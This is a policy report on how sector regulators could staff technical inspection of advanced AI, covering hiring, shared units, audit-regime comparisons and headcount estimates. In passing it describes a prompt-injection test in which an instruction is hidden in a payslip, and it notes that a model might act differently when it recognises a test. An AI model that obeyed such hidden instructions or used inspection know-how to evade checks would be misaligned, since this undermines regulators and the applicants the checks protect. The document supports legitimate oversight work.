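# Building technical inspection capacity across many regulators for AI oversight

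## Technical inspection and the shortage of people who can do it

Technical inspection of AI means examining an AI system, its records and its maker closely enough to confirm or refute the maker's claims about the system. The work falls mostly to sector regulators, public bodies that each oversee one industry or subject, such as banking, medicines or aviation. They already have legal powers and know their industries, but few employ people who can test advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products that companies build on them. A regulator without such people can hire them, share them with other regulators, borrow them or pay outsiders, and the choice affects whether its inspections are trustworthy.

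### From reading the file to testing the system

Suppose a mid-sized bank buys access to a general-purpose model from an AI developer and builds a lending assistant on it. The assistant reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements and recommends whether the loan officer should approve the loan. The bank's regulator wants to know whether the assistant is safe.

The supervisor can start by asking for the file: a description of the system, the bank's validation report, the results of its fairness tests, and the minutes of the committee that approved the launch. An examiner with no AI training can use it to check that somebody outside the project signed the validation and that the tests came before the launch. But the examiner cannot tell from the file whether its numbers are accurate for the system now running. The developer may have updated the model since the tests. The bank's test applications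 may have been much tidier than the ones real customers send, or the team may have run the tests five times and reported the best run.

Inspectors would first establish which version of the model is running, what standing instructions the bank gives it, and what other software it can reach. Then they would repeat a sample of the bank's own tests from the raw records and see whether the results match. After that they would write tests the bank has not seen. They might take five hundred past applications, change only the applicant's name or neighbourhood, run both the original and the altered applications, and count how often the recommendation changes. Because these models can give different answers to the same question, inspectors have to run each application several times to avoid mistaking random variation for discrimination. They might also hide an instruction to approve the loan in a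 payslip and see whether the model follows it. At the end they could mark each of the bank's claims as confirmed, refuted or unsettled.

The order of work would be the same for a model that defends the bank's network, but someone on the team would need to know how attackers think. Questions about such models became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model prompted regulators to ask banks about their ageing systems, as Reuters reported in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

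Even honest paperwork has limits. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think-tank, argues in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) that nobody can infer the significance of an AI system's outputs directly from its code or documentation, and that people have to interpret them in a context of use. He contrasts AI with aircraft and reactors, which engineers can specify and whose behaviour they can trace to its causes. This goes a little far as a case against paperwork, since documents do establish who approved what and when. His argument also counts against purely technical inspection. If a test flips the decision on forty of five hundred loan applications, somebody who knows lending law still has to say how many are too many.

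Some official schemes fall between reading a firm's documents and testing its system. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms, runs a programme called AI Live Testing. According to the OECD's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, FCA specialists hold workshops with a firm, review its system's design, data, robustness and security, and point out gaps in how the firm tests and monitors. They do no hands-on testing, and the firm produces all the evidence. The firm takes part voluntarily and receives no approval or audit at the end. The FCA designed the programme this way so that responsibility stays with the firm. Its specialists can spot a badly designed test, but they cannot independently detect a false result.

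An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tests with the altered names and the doctored payslip are both evaluations. An audit compares a company's system or conduct with a stated standard and ends with the auditor's signed opinion. An auditor may run evaluations to reach that opinion or may only read documents, so the word "audit" alone does not indicate how thorough the inspection was.

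How closely inspectors can examine a model depends on their access, which comes in three levels. With black-box access, they see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can submit an application and read the recommendation. Grey-box access adds some of the inner workings or settings, such as the standing instructions or the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training that determine what it does. Black-box access is enough to test whether changing the name on an application changes the recommendation. Inspectors will often want more access to find out why the recommendation changes, or whether the model would behave differently if it recognised a test.

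In the lending example, the bank may have little more than black-box access itself because the model belongs to the developer, and the supervisor cannot use its power over the bank to get access the bank lacks. This situation is common. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of financial firms said they ran internal work on models from outside suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives financial authorities some direct oversight of critical technology suppliers, but it does not reach every AI developer, as Fernández, Charnay and colleagues point out in an article for S&P Global, a financial data and ratings company.

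### Why many regulators need the same people

Financial regulation in the OECD's mostly rich, democratic member countries is broadly technology-neutral, so the rules on lending apply whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Where other sectors follow the same principle, whoever already oversees an activity also oversees the AI used in it. The lending assistant alone could concern four authorities. The banking supervisor worries about bad loans, the consumer regulator about unfair refusals, the data protection authority about what happens to the payslips, and the competition authority about how many banks rely on the same developer. The same underlying model may also be summarising patient notes in a hospital, where different regulators have to ask much the same technical questions.

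Each regulator needs inspection skills only occasionally. If a regulator sees three AI systems a year that are serious enough to inspect, and each takes a specialist in adversarial testing a month, that is a quarter of a full-time job. A good specialist will not stay for the other nine months of routine work, and a generalist who does this three times a year will never get very good at it. Ten such regulators together have enough work for two and a half full-time jobs, which would keep a small team in practice.

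Not everyone agrees that regulators need technical inspection only occasionally. In the UNESCO volume, Zandermann proposes monitoring AI systems' behaviour continuously instead of auditing them periodically. The OECD article adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can take more paths than anyone can test before launch, so a single inspection at the start will miss things. If regulators adopted continuous monitoring, each would have steadier work for its own technical staff. But much of that work would probably be reading logs and following up alerts, which ordinary supervisors could learn to do. Regulators would still only occasionally need to design a new test for an unfamiliar model.

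### What regulators report about the gap

The best numbers come from finance. The Cambridge survey, conducted online from October 2025 to January 2026, covered 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Of these authorities, 79 were in emerging and developing economies and 51 in advanced ones. Only two operated in North America.

Only 20% of the authorities described their own use of AI as advanced, compared with 40% of financial firms. Using AI does not teach an authority to test it, but an authority that uses none is unlikely to have staff who know how it fails. The authorities' limited knowledge of the AI in the firms they oversee matters more for inspection, because a supervisor who does not know where the models are cannot choose which to inspect. Of the 120 authorities that answered the question, 24% collect data on the industry's adoption of AI,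 and 43% neither do so nor plan to within two years. Only 16% collect data on the risks and governance of firms' AI models.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that 47% of authorities named AI talent as an obstacle to their own adoption of AI, a figure that is easy to misquote as being about oversight. Among financial firms the share was 41%, so the two sides are short of the same people and presumably competing for them. When asked what held them back from monitoring AI in the industry, 62% of authorities in emerging and developing economies and 41% in advanced economies named insufficient technical expertise in AI. Combining the counts gives 70 of 130 authorities, or 54%.

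Answers to the same question give some evidence on whether a lack of skill is the main obstacle. The OECD's *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* argues that member countries have appropriate rules for AI in finance, and that the difficulty may lie in how supervisors interpret and apply them. The Cambridge answers are mostly consistent with this, but 22% of authorities in advanced economies and 29% elsewhere said they lacked a clear mandate or legal authority, so hiring specialists would not be enough for them. Only 8% in each group complained of reluctant or unresponsive firms. That could mean that firms cooperate, but since few authorities collect even basic data, it could equally mean that most have not yet asked for anything a firm would refuse.

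The State of SupTech Report 2025, a second survey, found a similar shortage. It comes from the Cambridge SupTech Lab and a company called Digital Transformation Solutions; "suptech" is technology that supervisors use in their own work. Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, puts its 2025 sample at 148 authorities in 105 countries. Fernández and colleagues report that 54% of these authorities said they had insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models, and 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation generally. Digital Transformation Solutions, which also contributed to the S&P Global article, owns a digital-transformation platform for governments, so it has some commercial interest in the gap. The two figures of 54% should not count as independent confirmation, because the questions differed and two worldwide surveys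 of financial authorities within about a year of each other probably reached many of the same offices.

A larger weakness of both surveys is that officials assessed their own institutions. No one tested whether the 148 supervisors could find a fault in a model. An official who wants a bigger budget has a reason to overstate the shortage, while one who has never seen a technical inspection may not know what is missing. The Cambridge researchers warn that organisations already engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer, which would make the true gap wider than the reported one. The percentages also count an authority with fifty staff the same as one with five thousand, and they include no headcount, so a finance ministry cannot use them to work out how many people to fund. Both surveys cover only finance. There is less evidence for other sectors, though one source is the Alan Turing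 Institute's study of UK regulators.

Still, 79% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey listed investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments among their priorities for AI oversight, compared with 44% of the firms they oversee. This tied with clearer guidance as the authorities' top priority.

### Five ways to get the skill, and six tests of the result

A regulator short of specialists has five main ways to find them, which differ in who employs the specialists, who decides what they investigate, and who pays.

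| Arrangement | Who employs the specialist | Who sets the questions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The sector regulator | The sector regulator | The sector regulator |
| Shared unit | One body on behalf of several regulators | The regulators that use it | The regulators jointly, or the government |
| Secondment | The specialist's home organisation | The regulator that borrows the specialist | Either side, by agreement |
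| Commissioned expert | An outside firm or university | The regulator | The regulator or the inspected company |
| Company-hired auditor | An outside firm | The company, within any standard the law sets | The company |

A shared unit is one team of specialists that serves several regulators. An AI testing institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, can play a similar role, although governments did not necessarily set theirs up for that purpose. A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one body while still belonging to another. Several authorities can also pool staff in a joint team under one leader. In the last two rows of the table, the company under review may pay in both cases, but a commissioned expert takes instructions from the regulator, while a company-hired auditor takes them from the company.

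Whichever route the regulator takes, somebody will contest the outcome. The bank will look for flaws in the inspection if the supervisor stops the lending assistant, and refused applicants may do the same if the supervisor lets it run. Six tests help judge whether the inspection would withstand such a challenge.

Inspectors need the skill to design the right tests and read the results correctly. Without it, a clean report may only mean that they missed the fault. They also need access to as much of the system and its records as the claim they are checking requires. If they see only a part that the company chose, they can vouch only for that part.

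Independent inspectors do not depend on the company for money or future work, and have not been captured, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees or to share its point of view. A favourable verdict from inspectors who lack independence is weak evidence, because they might have reached it whatever they found. Speed matters because the developer keeps changing the model, so a finding that arrives too late describes a system the bank no longer runs.

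The test of continuity is whether people, notes and test materials carry over from one inspection to the next. If they do not, nobody can tell whether the bank repaired last year's fault, or whether a better score reflects a better model or an easier test. The sixth test is whether inspectors have legal authority to demand records and testing, pass findings to other authorities that need them, and act on the results. Inspectors who can visit only by invitation will tend to see the companies with the least to hide.

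## Estimating how many inspectors advanced AI needs

The number of AI inspectors a country needs depends on how many inspections there are and how much work each one takes, and neither figure is well known. Following an inspection of the bank's lending assistant from start to finish makes the work per inspection easier to estimate.

### The work in one inspection

Inspectors start by turning a worry into a claim they can check. "The assistant is fair" is too vague, but a test can refute "Changing only the applicant's name does not change the recommendation more often than chance would." Choosing the claim requires someone who knows lending law and someone who knows how these models fail. This step takes very little work, but if they choose badly, the team will spend months on the wrong question.

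A lawyer and an engineer then arrange access. The lawyer works out what the regulator can demand and from whom. The engineer lists what the tests require: a copy of the assistant that has the bank's real settings but serves no customers, the logs, an account without usage limits, and a promise that the developer will not swap the model during testing. Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If the documents are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the evaluators can work through an API, an interface through which software sends requests to the model, or ask for the source code. Developers who refuse face fines.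 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, cannot compel disclosure and that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time. Inspections that rely on voluntary cooperation can stall while specialists wait, and estimates of hours worked leave out that waiting time.

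Building the tests takes the most skill. The name test needs a control as well as the five hundred altered applications, so the inspectors also submit each original twice and count how often the recommendation changes when the application hasn't. To make the doctored payslips, they need somebody who thinks like a fraudster. Existing test software helps with the basic mechanics of running the tests, but engineers still have to fit it to the bank's system.

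Running the tests mostly takes computing power and time. Five hundred applications in two versions, with ten repeats each, make 10,000 runs. If each run cost ten cents, the total would be $1,000, far less than a week of the team's salaries. Costs are higher when the system is an agent that works for hours on each task. White-box work also adds to the cost, because the inspectors need machines big enough to run the model itself. Developers guard their weights closely, so that work would probably happen on the developer's own computers, under security rules that slow it down.

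Suppose the recommendation changes for 40 of the 500 applications when the name changes, and for 15 of the 500 when nothing does. The difference is five percentage points, and a rough calculation of the sampling error puts the true difference between about two and eight points. A statistician can calculate this, but the team still has to check that the changes go against the same group of applicants, since changes in both directions would suggest an unstable model more than a biased one. Then a lawyer has to say whether the difference breaks the law.

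Judging is harder when the inspectors have less expertise than the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites the UK institute's Trends Report as evidence that some capabilities already exceed its evaluators' expertise. If nobody on the team can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, the team has to find an outside specialist or settle for a weaker conclusion.

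Finally, the inspectors write the report, give the developer a chance to correct factual errors, and return after the developer has made its fixes. The second visit needs some new tests, because the developer may have tuned the model to pass the old ones. It may also lead to orders. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, and can make a developer's promises legally binding.

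### Models and products

Some of this work concerns the underlying model and some concerns the bank's product. A bank, a hospital and an airline all have reason to care whether the model will help write malicious software or tends to obey instructions hidden in documents. One competent team can test each version of the model once for these things and pass the results to every regulator.

The name test is a product test, because its result depends on the bank's standing instructions, the documents the assistant sees, the loan officers who read its advice and the law on lending. A hospital regulator would learn almost nothing from it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, stresses that evaluators must work out what a model's behaviour means for specific tasks, and that individual police forces cannot each build that skill. It recommends a single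 body with regulatory authority for policing. So a sector may need to share specialists even for product tests. The paper also warns that such a body could become the only one able to check its own evaluations.

The division is less clear in practice. The bank may run an older version of the model or one the developer adjusted for the bank, and the bank's settings may weaken a safeguard that worked in the general test. A sector team should therefore repeat a sample of the general tests on the product.

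European law divides responsibility along similar lines. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and some products whose maker also built the underlying model. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, amendments to the AI Act leave several groups of these products to national authorities, including those used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The lending assistant would stay with national authorities in any case, because the bank built the product and another company built the model.

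The staff needed for general model testing grows with the number of model releases, while the staff needed for product testing grows with the number of products serious enough to inspect. The most detailed published estimate covers only model testing.

### Nine audit regimes and a rule for choosing auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in nine existing audit regimes in other industries. They use "audit" broadly, to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring. Eight of the regimes are American and cover the certification of aircraft, medical devices and radio equipment; company accounts; credit ratings of securities; and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each regime, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and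 who judges it.

Public bodies do more of this work where an audit is "critical", which the researchers define by four factors:

- the auditor has to see sensitive information;
- checking the company's claims is expensive;
- the risks are poorly understood;
- failure could seriously harm people outside the company.

Aviation scores high enough that the public regulator takes part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors. Market concentration matters too, because a public body can examine a few large firms directly but not thousands of small ones.

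To compare industries, the researchers used proxies to score each factor low, medium or high. For uncertainty, they used the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft. For likely harm to outsiders, they used Britain's National Risk Register, even for American industries. These measures are crude, and they leave AI's position uncertain. Its average across all the scored factors, on a scale from one to three, could be from 1.7 to 2.86. Credit ratings score 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so AI could rank from slightly above credit ratings to slightly above nuclear cybersecurity.

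They use the cases to derive a three-step rule for choosing auditors. Policymakers first ask whether an audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work, and auditors chosen by the company are acceptable only where the risks are well understood and the procedure is standard. Policymakers then consider efficiency, meaning who already has the staff, skill and access, or could build them fastest. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided the audits need no sensitive information. Finally, policymakers use those answers to choose among the available auditors.

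For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in grey-box and white-box testing for critical risks, such as help with weapons. They would leave audits of company governance, most security audits and simple black-box benchmarks (standard question sets with a score) to private firms under public oversight. They assume that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes prevents harm, so a regime could fit their pattern and still miss serious faults.

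### Scaling staff from aircraft to AI

The researchers then counted the public employees who do audit work in seven of the American regimes, leaving out defence contractors because the data were incomplete. They divided each count by the regulated industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion |
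|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.24 | under 30 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | about 0 | under 30 |

The researchers rank nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices as the most critical and concentrated regimes. They conclude that if advanced AI stays similarly critical and concentrated, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US will need hundreds of full-time equivalents for auditing, most of them technical. Specialists make up 70–90% of the audit staff in aviation and medical devices, whereas a body that mainly oversees private auditors can rely more on generalists. The researchers also suggest keeping some spare capacity, or a list of accredited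 outside experts, for surges in work.

They call the calculation "only a first, simplistic estimate" and concede that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits. According to the appendix, official documents rarely list how many people do audits, so the researchers often divided a department's staff equally among its listed duties. For aviation, they took a third of the 5,140 people who oversee flight standards, subtracted a fifth of that third for enforcement work, and added a third of the 1,354 people who certify aircraft. If the real split is uneven, the resulting estimate of 1,822 is wrong by an unknown amount.

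The nuclear figure is even less reliable. Its 36 people are 12 who work on cybersecurity, 12 on plant workers' fitness for duty and 12 on mock armed attacks. The appendix lists the American market for nuclear-plant cybersecurity as $0.36 billion. Dividing 36 by that gives 100 people per billion dollars, not the 66.67 in the table. Counting only the 12 cybersecurity staff gives 33. Scaled to $25 billion, the need for AI inspectors could be about 830 or 2,500, depending on which staff are counted. The accounting row counts too few people, because it includes two officials who deal with the board that inspects audit firms but leaves out the board's own inspectors.

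Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of inspection work. If the industry's revenue doubled to $50 billion, aviation's ratio would give about 1,450 inspectors instead of 720, even if companies released no more models than before. A price war would lower the estimate by cutting revenue. A company that gave away a dangerous model would create a good deal of inspection work without adding any revenue.

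### Counting from the tasks up

Stein and colleagues also made an estimate that does not depend on revenue. They asked 11 specialists how many people an audit of one advanced model or one significant update would need, and for how long. Three worked at AI developers, three in regulators' AI audit teams, three at non-profits and two at universities.

The answers date from the first half of 2024 and include a forecast for one to three years later, assuming that AI proves highly critical. In the forecast, automated benchmarks would take one to three people for a week. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model to find dangerous abilities, would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Drawing out a model's hidden abilities with extra tools would take the same effort, as would studies of how people use the model and of its effects on society. Judging all the evidence would take 3 to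 20 people another month.

Adding the rows for testing a single model gives between about 47 and 429 person-months, or roughly 4 to 36 person-years. The sum exaggerates the spread, because the tasks are unlikely to all take their minimum time or all take their maximum. With ten major releases a year, it would imply some 40 to 360 people, which agrees loosely with "hundreds". The assumptions are also easy to see and change. For example, doubling the number of releases doubles the number of people. But the forecast comes from 11 people, several of whom work in the field that would grow. It covers neither enforcement nor repeat visits, because the researchers left out what happens after an audit for brevity.

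Newer estimates mostly concern the EU. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office needed more than 200 people to implement the AI Act, when about 30 were doing so. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports a proposal for 100 full-time equivalents in the Office's safety unit and 200 across all AI Act work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisors of general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, the Office's two main enforcement units had 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis's *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

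These figures are at the lower end of the "hundreds", but they do not confirm Stein and colleagues' arithmetic, since at least one source, Voss, was campaigning for a larger office. A more concrete comparison in *Regulating AI Agents* is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and employs 30 people, although its risk evaluations deal almost entirely with AI agents. METR also does research, so its headcount is not a direct estimate of the inspectors required, but it does suggest that a serious team for one family of risks needs dozens of people.

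### Ten regulators and twenty inspections

None of these estimates covers the product inspections that sector regulators would do. An invented case can illustrate the arithmetic. In it, ten regulators each expect two AI inspections a year, at random times. Each inspection takes four people three months: a sector expert who knows the law, an engineer who builds and runs the tests, an adversarial tester, and a statistician who also manages the project. They might spend two weeks on scoping and access, four on building tests, two on running them, three on judging and reporting the results, and one on checking the repair.

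An inspection that takes four people a quarter of a year uses one person-year of work, so twenty inspections a year need 20 person-years, or two per regulator. That is much more than the two and a half jobs that the ten regulators could offer adversarial testers alone, because it counts the whole team. The estimate leaves out holidays, training and time spent waiting for access, so the regulators would have to employ more than 20 people. How many more depends largely on whether they share staff.

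The total depends heavily on the invented inputs. The ten regulators would need only about three person-years if two people could finish an inspection in a month, but 80 if each inspection took eight people half a year. A regulator that has done a few inspections should use its own records instead of these guesses.

The estimate of 20 person-years also depends on somebody else having tested the underlying models. If each of the ten regulators repeated even the smallest full model evaluation implied by Stein and colleagues' ranges, about four person-years, they would need 40 person-years in total, twice what all their product inspections would take. Much of that work would duplicate what the other regulators did.

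The assumption most likely to fail is that inspections arrive at random. Ten regulators whose industries rely on the same few models may all need inspectors in the same week, for instance after researchers publish a serious flaw in one of them. An average of 20 person-years is a reasonable basis for a budget, but a team of that size could be far too small in a month when many regulators need inspectors at once.

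## Hiring specialists into each regulator

The most direct way for a regulator to get inspectors is to hire them. They work under its legal powers, learn the industry it oversees, and are still there when, for example, a bank replaces its AI lending assistant. Competition and vehicle-safety regulators have built technical teams this way, but some have struggled to keep them.

### Building the team

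A regulator that advertises one job covering lending law, test software, adversarial testing and statistics will probably find nobody to fill it. It would do better to split the work into jobs that people already do. It already has the expert in lending law. Even with only two AI inspections a year, it could keep an engineer and a statistician busy by giving them its other data work the rest of the time. A full-time adversarial tester would still not have enough to do.

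Pay is the obvious obstacle. The general pay scale for US federal employees stops a little under $200,000 a year, and experienced engineers at the leading AI companies can earn several times that, including shares. Governments can exempt particular jobs or whole agencies, and Congress lets the federal banking regulators set their own scales. Exempting a small team is cheap, since paying four specialists $150,000 more each would cost $600,000 a year. But companies can keep raising their offers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, and a good part of it will presumably pay the kind of people regulators want to hire.

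Slow hiring can do as much damage as low pay. To fill a post, a manager in a public body typically has to get it approved and graded, advertise it, hold scored interviews and wait for security vetting. Suppose specialists stay three years on average and replacing one takes nine months. Each post is then empty for a fifth of the time (0.75 years out of every 3.75). If an inspection team needs four people who each do a different job, the regulator has all four only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power).

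Persuading people to stay five years instead of three would reduce that 59% to 43%. Cutting the replacement time to three months would reduce it to 27%. The calculation optimistically assumes that people leave independently of one another, but it suggests that a regulator with no money for higher salaries can still gain a lot by keeping a list of candidates it has already interviewed. It can also train its specialists to cover for each other.

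Pay structure and colleagues also affect how long specialists stay. In many public bodies the only route to higher pay is managing people, so a good tester who wants to keep testing has to leave to earn more. Senior technical grades that pay the same as management grades would fix that. Specialists also need colleagues who can check their work. If a regulator employs only one AI engineer, nobody else there can tell whether that engineer's tests are any good.

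### What technology units have done

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which polices mergers, monopolies and unfair treatment of consumers, began hiring technical specialists early. It announced a Data, Technology and Analytics unit in October 2018. By May 2019 it had recruited 15 data scientists in six months, according to a CMA blog post (2019). The unit had almost 50 people by 2022.

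*The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (CMA, 2022) lists the unit's skills as data science, engineering, technology insight, behavioural science, digital forensics and eDiscovery (searching the huge sets of documents that companies hand over in an investigation). The CMA also reports that the unit brought value to its cases, but the agency was judging its own creation, so this is better evidence of what the unit worked on than of how much difference it made. Still, the CMA started with data scientists, whom nearly every investigation can use, and added narrower specialists as the unit grew. Other regulators could hire in the same order.

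The CMA example is less informative about recruiting people who can test advanced AI. A data scientist who can analyse a company's prices may not know how to extract a dangerous ability from a model, and the CMA made its first hires years before AI companies began paying what they do now. Teams can also shrink as their responsibilities grow. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that staffing at the Digital Markets Unit, a separate CMA team, has fallen by 16% since the start of 2025, when the unit gained its powers over the biggest technology companies.

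Ofcom, the British communications regulator, employs technologists. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which covers competition and consumer protection, opened an Office of Technology in 2023.

### The American cuts of 2025

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of American cars, including driverless ones. In February 2025 it laid off 4% of its staff (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). The team that oversees the safety of autonomous vehicles was losing a much larger share, almost half of its members, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025).

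Federal employees have little protection against dismissal in their first year or two, so a recently recruited team is the easiest to cut. NHTSA then lost more people through buyouts, which were on course to reduce its staff by more than a quarter, according to Allwork.Space (2025). Buyouts appeal most to people with good offers elsewhere, who in a technical agency are often the engineers.

The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the department had cut no safety-critical employees and would rehire in some areas if necessary. In March 2025 the US health department announced some 3,500 job cuts at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, and similarly said that reviewers and inspectors would not be affected. Such assurances cover only certain jobs, but inspectors of AI products also depend on the statisticians, software engineers and IT staff who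 prepare the tests. Rehiring isn't a quick remedy either, because a regulator that dismisses a team loses its notes and working habits as well as its people.

NHTSA's (2026) organisation chart from February shows heads of vehicle safety research and of enforcement, but no permanent head of rulemaking, no head of research and program development and no chief information officer. The agency nevertheless continued its work on automated driving in the second half of 2025, according to its March report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026). It was finishing introductory research into the AI techniques that driving systems use, and developing ways to test how those systems respond to their surroundings. It had also exempted vehicles made by Zoox, an American robotaxi company, under a programme for unconventional designs, and planned three proposals to adapt safety standards to vehicles without manual controls.

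NHTSA is still producing research and rules, but its published work doesn't show whether it has rebuilt its inspection team. The report to Congress gives no staff numbers, and rewriting a windscreen-wiper standard for a driverless car takes different skills from finding out why a driving system failed to brake.

### Examiners who stay with one company

Banking supervisors assign staff to particular firms more than most regulators do. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Some American examiners have permanent desks inside the banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Both groups spend most of their time reading banks' reports and meeting bank staff, and occasionally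 investigate in more depth.

The essay recommends a similar arrangement for AI developers, and the staffing looks manageable. By its count, three to six American companies are working on the most advanced models. Assigning 15 to 20 supervisors to each would take 45 to 120 people, somewhat below the "hundreds" that Stein and colleagues estimated for auditing. Banks pay for much of their own supervision through fees, and AI companies could do the same. The case for dedicated staff is that a developer's systems change constantly, so someone who visits once a year has to start again each time. Resident staff would also see models while the company was still developing them or using them internally.

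Familiarity has a cost, which the essay divides into two kinds of capture. Examiners may go easy on a firm that could later hire them at a much higher salary, or they may come to share its outlook after years of daily contact. The essay takes its remedies from a paper by the legal scholar Peter Wills:

- moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before joining a firm they supervised;
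- examining one issue across several firms at once;
- having other organisations review their work.

These remedies can make hiring harder. Suppose an AI specialist could earn $300,000 a year more in industry than at the regulator. A two-year wait before joining a developer would cost them $600,000, on top of the pay they gave up while working for the government. Few candidates would accept those terms without compensation. Rotation is also awkward, because it discards the detailed knowledge that justified assigning people to one company, and with three to six developers there are few places to rotate to. Examining the same issue at every company seems the least burdensome of the four, since the specialist gives up nothing and the regulator can compare companies.

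### Silicon Valley Bank

Good access and detailed knowledge don't guarantee that a regulator will act. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Since 2019, the Federal Reserve had issued the bank 54 supervisory findings, which are formal demands to fix weaknesses. At the end of 2022, 31 were still open, triple the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

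In its review, published seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the ones they found. The Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) found that supervisors had identified various problems but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023) highlighted the review's further criticism that supervisors were unwilling to be hard on management.

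May 2023 testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputes this picture of timid supervisors. According to the testimony, they were assertive enough but focused on compliance processes and governance, and they neither ranked their demands nor aimed them at the financial risks that caused the bank to fail. If that is right, tougher enforcement would have improved the bank's procedures, but the bank might still have failed.

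Both accounts can be partly true, and the evidence doesn't settle how much weight each deserves. The Federal Reserve (2023) assigned the review to staff who had not supervised the bank, but they were still reviewing their own institution, and they warned that they wrote with hindsight and under time pressure. The disagreement matters for AI inspection because the LessWrong essay recommends that AI supervisors follow the Fed in examining a company's risk management first and investigating the risks directly only when something looks wrong. The testimony describes how that approach can fail. Inspectors of the lending assistant might record thirty faults in the bank's paperwork and give the successful payslip attack the same priority as a missing signature. They would need to rank their findings by likely harm and set deadlines for fixing the worst ones, with penalties for missing them.

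The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examined Signature Bank, which failed the same week, but the agency's New York office could not adequately staff a team dedicated to the bank. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that persistent shortages of examiners left some reviews late and others undone. The FDIC had these shortages even though it can set its own pay scale, so the power to pay more does not always fill posts. People who can test advanced AI are harder to find than bank examiners.

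### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something close to resident examiners for AI developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five principles for American legislation. One is embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a developer and have access like an employee's. The others cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of development. In an earlier essay, he compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks.

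Anthropic has already started, voluntarily, to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, as the company announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six-person team has company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides for itself what falls into those categories.

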